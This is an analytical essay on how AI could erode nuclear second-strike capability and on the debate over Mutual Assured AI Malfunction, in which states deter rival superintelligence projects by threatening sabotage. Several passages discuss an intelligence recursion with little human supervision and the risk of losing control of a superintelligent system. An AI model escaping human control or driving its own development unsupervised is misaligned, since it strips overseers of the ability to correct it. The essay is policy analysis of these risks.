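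Some states have also prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", which Winter-Levy describes as a system for automatic retaliation. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, however, most accounts suggest it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff did not respond.

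### Missile defence

AI could help interceptors by predicting where a missile is going and by distinguishing real warheads from decoys. Decoys work in space because, without air to slow it down, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. To train a system to tell them apart, the defender needs data on its rival's decoys, but the rival has good reason to hide them and could alter its missile tests to mislead anyone collecting the data. Adding a decoy is also usually cheaper than adding an interceptor. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

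### How much is enough?

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. At 95 percent per launcher, it is under 1 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one. This assumes that finding a launcher always means destroying it.

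An attacker with a missile shield doesn't have to destroy every launcher, because the shield can stop a few missiles. If four interceptors always stop one incoming object, America's 44 interceptors can stop 11 single-warhead missiles. If each missile also releases three convincing decoys, stopping it takes 16 interceptors, so the 44 can stop only two missiles.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Average number missed | None missed | Two or fewer missed | Eleven or fewer missed |
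|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 92% | over 99% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 12% | over 99% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.2% | 70% |

At 95 percent, a missile shield that faces no decoys raises the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from almost zero to near certainty. Three decoys per missile reduce that chance to 12 percent. The table covers only mobile launchers. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's upper figure, so missing even one submarine could ruin the attack.

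Real errors would be correlated. If one type of netting defeats the attacker's radar, it hides every launcher underneath it. A system might have a 99 percent chance of finding all 100 launchers and a 1 percent chance of finding none. It would still find each launcher 99 percent of the time, but the chance of complete success would be 99 percent instead of the 37 percent expected with independent errors, and failure would leave 100 missiles instead of one or two. This could make a first strike look more tempting. But the attacker has no good way to learn whether the chance of total failure is 1 percent or 20 percent, because nobody can rehearse an attack on every launcher, silo and submarine at once.

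Advocates of damage limitation would accept less than complete success. Winter-Levy treats how much damage a country can accept as a political question, which better sensors cannot resolve.

### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale argues that nuclear deterrence has been protected more by cost than by physical limits. A state could in principle build enough satellites, drones and interceptors for a first strike, but its rival could counter them for far less money. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, each dollar spent on missiles forces the other side to spend ten. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this by automating most design and engineering work. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the missile builder would have to spend ten dollars for each dollar the defender spent.

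Cutting an interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 would be a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold reduction by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile. A defence that needed four interceptors per warhead would still cost four times as much as the missiles.

Interceptors compare better on cost if a first strike destroys most of the rival's missiles before launch. If it destroys 90 percent of them, the rival has to build ten missiles, for $10 million, to be able to launch one more. The four interceptors needed to stop that missile would cost $40 million at the old price and $4 million at the new one. A tenfold cut in the price of interceptors could therefore be enough to reverse the cost advantage, provided that the attacker can already destroy 90 percent of the missiles at a reasonable price.

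The evidence for a tenfold cost reduction is fairly weak. Pimpale uses the accounts of two space launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials, welding, assembly and launch operations. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reach tenfold, the direct costs would also have to fall by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths, but Pimpale's forecast does not rely on better robots.

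Pimpale answers that a lot of intellectual labour goes into components too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The difference mostly pays for research and qualification testing, and these costs are spread over few units. This is a good example, but testing still requires someone to shake the device and put it in a vacuum chamber. A company making tens of thousands of interceptors would also spread its research costs over many more units, so it would gain less from automating research.

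Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that engaging ten missiles would take 7,800 satellites, or 780 per missile. Intercontinental missiles cost tens of millions of dollars. If they cost $50 million each and the rival had to build ten to get one into the air, the defender would break even at about $640,000 per satellite, which a mass producer might reach. If missiles cost $1 million each, the break-even price would be only about $13,000, even with ten built for each one launched. Satellites in low orbit also need replacing every few years, which adds to the defender's costs.

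Pimpale also thinks accurate, low-yield warheads could weaken the taboo against nuclear use by reducing a first strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands. This may be possible against fixed silos, but it would be much harder against a truck somewhere in an area of 310 square kilometres, because a small warhead has to land close to its target.

### Superintelligence

All of these estimates assume methods that people already understand. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might invent others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a way to speed up all future military innovation and distinguishes two levels of advantage it might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, perhaps with better drones or a cyberweapon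 that suddenly destroyed critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly", which other writers call a decisive strategic advantage, would also upset the nuclear balance and leave every rival at one state's mercy. The paper suggests that a strategic monopoly could come from a "transparent ocean" in which no submarine can hide, from finding every mobile launcher, or from a missile defence that stops all retaliation.

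Subnuclear dominance would matter a great deal. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country that lost the AI race but kept its nuclear deterrent would lose proxy wars and its power to police the world, but could still defend its own territory. Winter-Levy gives the example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times larger than North Korea's, yet they have little ability to force Pyongyang to give up anything it really cares about. It may be hard to keep a conflict below the nuclear level, because a government whose power grid and hospitals had just failed might well consider nuclear retaliation.

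Superintelligence may not quickly produce a strategic monopoly, because armed forces have to test new technology, rewrite their doctrine and train people to use it. Perry World House argues that how fast militaries absorb AI matters more than how fast AI changes, and that they absorb it slowly. But this argument is based on experience with ordinary military technology. Superintelligence might also speed up testing and planning, though a president would still have to approve an attack.

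Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The system would also have to be right about every countermeasure. AI may also make deception easier, as the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Geist's view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" and so help nuclear deterrence survive. An attacker's superintelligent AI might see through a much weaker AI's deception, but the president would still have to trust that it had.

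Winter-Levy, like Peters, points out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. American leaders did not think the public would accept an unprovoked attack, and they did not want another war. But the United States still had only about 50 bombs in 1948, so it could not have been confident of a quick victory. A government with a reliable first strike would be more tempted to attack.

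Technical superiority also does not always bring political control. The United States was far more advanced than North Vietnam and the Taliban but lost to both. In those wars, however, it had to hold territory and govern people who resisted, whereas a state with a strategic monopoly could demand concessions without occupying anything. The examples are therefore better evidence against one state running the world than against it coercing its rivals.

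### The speed of progress

Winter-Levy thinks much depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, a rival's old ways of hiding may stop working before its new ones are ready.

AI is improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of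 AI, its staff found none of the results useful. This difference matters for a first strike because processing satellite images has checkable answers, at least in training, while deciding whether an enemy has fooled you mostly takes judgment.

AI progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this as a reason to expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

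A state facing a tenfold annual improvement in AI could put up netting and build decoys in months, and disperse its launchers in hours. New missile submarines would be too slow a response, since a navy can take most of a decade to build one. The faster measures do not require equally good AI, but the state does need to know that its forces are in danger. A rival would notice if the United States put thousands of new sensors in the ocean or began building a large missile defence system, but it might not notice if the United States started using better software on images it was already collecting. Winter-Levy therefore thinks advances in intelligence processing could open a more dangerous gap than large construction projects.

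### Chinese fears and their consequences

Chinese experts have worried about this for years. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng at Tsinghua University, who argued that AI could upset the nuclear balance just by making retaliation less credible. They said American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased concern in China and Russia, and that better tracking could put leaders under pressure to strike first, or set off an arms race in which countries deployed unsafe AI. They also saw solutions, including stronger silos, deception and attacks on the enemy's sensors, and thought better reconnaissance could reassure governments that distrust each other.

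Other Chinese writers have focused on cyberattacks and drones. The Jamestown Foundation's survey quotes a 2021 article in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, which warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and threaten China's ability to retaliate, giving an adversary "unilaterally assured destruction". Some Chinese experts disagree, pointing out that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy hardened silos, and that flying and underwater drones would struggle to search mountain caves and open ocean. Winter-Levy and Lalwani have much the same doubts.

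Even a mistaken fear of American AI could lead China to build more warheads. If a Chinese planner wants 60 warheads to survive a first strike and expects 20 percent of the force to survive, China needs 300. If better American AI lowers that estimate to 10 percent, China needs 600, and at 5 percent it needs 1,200. The planner would ask for the extra warheads whether or not the American system worked, and Washington would see only the larger arsenal, not the reason for it.

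Launch on warning is a cheaper response, because a state that uses it depends much less on its missiles surviving an attack. But leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. States could also let lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons, or drive mobile launchers faster to make them harder to hit. Both would protect the ability to retaliate but cause more accidents. Goldstein and Salib add that more countries might build "dead hand" systems.

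China already has the radars and infrared satellites it needs for launch on warning. The United States requires two different types of sensor to confirm an attack before it retaliates, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably lacks this safeguard. Chinese researchers are instead using AI to combine data from several sensors into a single assessment, partly to save time. This can correct for a fault in one sensor, but it may also hide a conflict between radar and satellite data. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found more concern about missing a real attack than about false alarms. That priority is understandable in a country that fears a disarming strike, but Chinese secrecy makes it hard to be sure how the system works.

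## Are rival AI projects mutually vulnerable in the way nuclear powers are?

A government might attack a rival's AI project because it fears what the project could produce, even if AI never comes close to defeating a nuclear arsenal. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that this fear could keep the peace. They propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage its project and so has a reason not to try.

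### The argument for MAIM

If the United States were about to build a superintelligence, it might be able to use the system to dominate China, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including China. Beijing would have a reason to stop the project in either case. An American promise to use the system peacefully would do little to reassure Beijing, since nobody could enforce the promise once the system was built.

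*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that Beijing also has the means to sabotage a US project. Advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters too large and hot to bury easily. Most labs have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Protecting all of this would take time and money that the project needs for research. A government that expects to lose its project should decide not to start, and the same reasoning applies to a Chinese project.

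They most want to deter an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. A six-month lead may not matter much at ordinary speed, but if a recursion made research ten times faster, the same lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Humans would also supervise very little of the work, so the risk of losing control would be higher.

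The possible responses to a threatening AI project escalate from covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on datacenters, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with a milder response gives the other government a chance to back down.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes measures to keep the regime stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, build datacenters in remote places where an attack would kill few people, and allow inspections. They would also not harden datacenters against attack, a norm modelled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which left American and Soviet cities exposed.

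### Retaliation and pre-emption

MAIM takes its name and some of its logic from MAD, but the two would work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Launching a nuclear attack | Building a dominant AI |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Effect of the response | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or ends the project |
| What has to stay exposed | Cities | Datacenters |
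| What has to survive | Nuclear forces | The means of sabotage |
| Evidence of the forbidden act | Radar and satellites detect missiles | Spies and inspectors must judge a project's progress |

Michael Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM would institutionalise first strikes, whereas Cold War deterrence rested on neither side being able to launch a successful one. He and his RAND Corporation colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had earlier warned that MAIM risked a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

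Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM relies on pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison somewhat helps their critics, because Iran, unlike China and the United States, has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mutual nuclear vulnerability could therefore deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

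*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes another difference between nuclear deterrence and an AI race. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p, where V is what the state gains if the strike succeeds, p is the chance of success, D is the damage the state suffers if the strike fails, and I is the loss it incurs by attempting the strike. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, V must exceed 1,020 when the chance of success is 50%, and 9,100 when it is 10%. Waiting is safe for nuclear powers as long as both sides can retaliate, but in the paper's model of an AI race it is unsafe, because the winner dominates the loser completely and the loser also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. MAIM is meant to solve this problem by having states act before anyone wins.

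Schelling thought a nuclear standoff was safest when each side's cities were exposed to attack but its weapons were protected. MAIM requires the potential weapon to stay exposed, which by his reasoning should tempt each side to strike first. A defender of the MAIM paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, reasonably replies that sabotaging a rival's AI project does not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours, because its hackers and missiles are somewhere else. But this holds only while sabotage still works, and Mazarr expects that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack.

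Mazarr also doubts that the threat is believable, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Stopping one project at a few sites would require fewer strikes than stopping a whole industry, but a government would still have to decide that training an AI model, which most people regard as ordinary business, justified an attack on another nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms change, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They are right about 1930, but governments accepted MAD after seeing what nuclear weapons did to two cities, and they have seen nothing comparable from superintelligence.

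### Attribution

A country under nuclear attack usually knows whom to retaliate against. Wildeford and Delaney worry that the source of an AI-enabled attack could be much harder to identify. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this does not matter for MAIM, since a project that expects sabotage has a reason to stop regardless of who the saboteur is.

This is right about the bottom rung of the ladder, but it fits badly with their view that early sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, its developers may blame a bug. If they suspect sabotage, they may blame the wrong country. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it cannot otherwise compete. The United States could then retaliate against China for Russian sabotage.

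### Seeing what a rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is that governments can't reliably observe each other's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, computing power and datacenters are poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing a model that had cost considerably less than American ones.

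Raising a false alarm or missing a real bid for dominance could be disastrous. If a country watches 50 foreign AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance, and its analysts flag 5 percent of the harmless ones as threats, they will raise two or three false alarms and may still miss the real bid. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about which of them is ahead.

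Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, and inspections would help. "Superintelligence Strategy" says the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line but can get them only by threatening to respond when the rival crosses it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the suspicious project, but Abecassis compares that to blackmail.

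Spying is the obvious substitute for inspections, but a spy who can tell how good a model is may also be able to steal it. The commenter who defended the paper sees some benefit in theft because it narrows the gap between rivals, though the victim would presumably disagree.

### Recursion as a red line

An intelligence recursion may not be as easy to recognise as a nuclear explosion, because companies can hand over research to AI a little at a time. Strategists call this "salami slicing", because each slice is too thin to be worth fighting over. Hendrycks and Khoja define recursion as fully autonomous research, to distinguish it from research in which AI only assists. But a company could stay just short of that definition by keeping one human to approve each experiment.

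The point at which a rival's AI progress would justify sabotage has become harder to identify. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already have begun the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, and METR's estimate for Anthropic also suggests this. If progress at Anthropic sped up from twice the historical rate to three times and then four, a Chinese official would have trouble saying which increase justified sabotage.

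A limit on what AI can do, rather than on how companies do research, would also be hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues consider current assessments of AI's abilities imprecise and often wrong. Abecassis points out that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model can improve considerably after training. Foreign intelligence agencies would have to make the same judgments without full access to the models.

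Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence needs an exact line. The United States has never said precisely how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots near NATO territory, who are probably more cautious because they don't know exactly what would get them shot down. Ambiguity can deter, but in both examples the side being deterred knows when it is doing something hostile, whereas an engineer who gives an AI system a little more control over experiments may think of it as ordinary work.

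Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacenters, which are easier to monitor than autonomous research. But governments would then have to give up or postpone many of AI's benefits, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree to that now.

### How much time is there?

Even a clear red line would be useless if recursive self-improvement produced superintelligence before anyone could respond. Abecassis thinks this could plausibly happen, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have the process taking months to years. Delaney points out that MAIM requires progress slow enough for China to notice in time, but not so slow that China can keep up by copying or stealing American models and never needs to attack.

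A few months may also leave less time to act than it seems. Analysts would first have to notice the recursion and persuade their leaders that it was real. The leaders would then have to try the lower rungs of the escalation ladder and wait to see whether they worked. Skipping those rungs would save time but remove the other side's chance to back down.

### Would sabotage cost enough to deter?

Rehman and his colleagues object that a state that gives up its project is about as badly off as one whose project is destroyed by a rival, since both lose the project. To see when this is a problem, suppose that success is worth 100, the project costs 10, sabotage does no harm beyond ending the project, and staying out is worth zero.

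| Chance of escaping sabotage | Expected gain | Result after the cost of 10 | Extra penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | −5 | None |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | Any |
| 20% | 20 | +10 | More than 12.5 |
| 50% | 50 | +40 | More than 80 |

If a racing state has a 5 percent chance of escaping sabotage, racing has an expected loss, so sabotage deters it without further punishment. At 20 percent, racing has an expected gain of 10. To deter racing, the saboteur must impose an extra penalty, which the racing state will suffer 80 percent of the time. The penalty must exceed 12.5, because 80 percent of 12.5 is 10.

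These results depend heavily on the size of the prize. If success were worth 1,000, a 5 percent chance of escape would give an expected profit of 40, and racing would be worthwhile at any chance above 1 percent. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes the prize as something close to world domination, which makes it harder to argue that losing some datacenters would deter a government. Staying out may also be worth less than zero. If it carried a 20 percent chance of being dominated, at a loss of 100, the expected loss would be 20, and a government might prefer a race with an expected loss of 5, provided that racing removed the danger. Under MAIM, the government could sabotage the rival's project instead.

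Abecassis doubts that sabotage would end a project, because developers can restore an earlier version of a model and carry on. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. If the first attempt cost 10, each later one cost only 2, and each had a 5 percent chance of success, a state would need 20 attempts on average, at a total cost of 48. A patient government would still gain overall, but the delay might be worth a lot to a rival that used it to catch up.

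Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) starts as denial. Abecassis argues that to work, it would probably have to become punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that this would be far more dangerous. Some of the added punishment could be sanctions rather than military attacks, though.

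Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a state that will not give up, because the state has to spend money protecting its project and reveals its intentions by doing so. If protection raises the cost in the example from 10 to 25 and the chance of escape stays at 20 percent, racing now loses 5. But if protection also raises the chance of escape to 40 percent, racing gains 15, more than before. Their reply therefore works only if protecting an AI project is expensive and not very effective, and they think both are true at present.

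### Does Beijing see superintelligence as a threat?

MAIM can restrain the United States only if Chinese leaders are frightened enough to act. Chinese nuclear experts have worried for years that AI could reveal the location of China's mobile launchers, but that worry is about military uses of ordinary AI. It does not show that Chinese leaders expect an American superintelligence to dominate them.

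Mazarr reports that most studies of official Chinese thinking find no evidence that officials expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage to arrive soon. Chinese experts tend to see a gradual competition in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. According to Delaney, influential people in China are also more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to build superintelligence.

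Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. They may be, but their government may not take their advice. American rhetoric could still alarm Beijing. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese leader who took it literally would have good reason to worry. If Beijing became worried only after a recursion had begun, it would have little time to try the lower rungs of the escalation ladder first.

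Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, and lowering or raising each by ten points would change the result to 15 or 39 percent. Even so, a 25 percent chance is far too low to call the outcome "assured," as MAIM's name does.

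### Should states protect their datacenters?

Mazarr wants the two governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make such attacks harder by dispersing, hiding and hardening the facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by Frelinger and Mueller, also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient. These recommendations are almost the opposite of what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, though both sides appeal to the Cold War.

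Much of the disagreement is about whether hardening a datacenter is more like hardening a missile silo or building a national missile shield. A hardened silo makes a first strike less attractive, whereas a national shield can make one more attractive. If AI progress is gradual and both countries stay roughly level, as Mazarr expects, a hardened datacenter is more like the silo. If one project could suddenly produce a decisive strategic advantage, hardening it would look to a rival like preparation for an attack. Neither government can be sure which is true, and the same hardening could reassure one and alarm the other.

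The vulnerability that MAIM relies on may not last. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect better algorithms, chips and distributed training methods to eventually make huge datacenters unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as something to maintain for some years, until states can move to a verifiable regime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer. But they also expect AI to help projects defend themselves against hackers and spies. If those defences became good enough, a government could stop a rival's project only with missiles.
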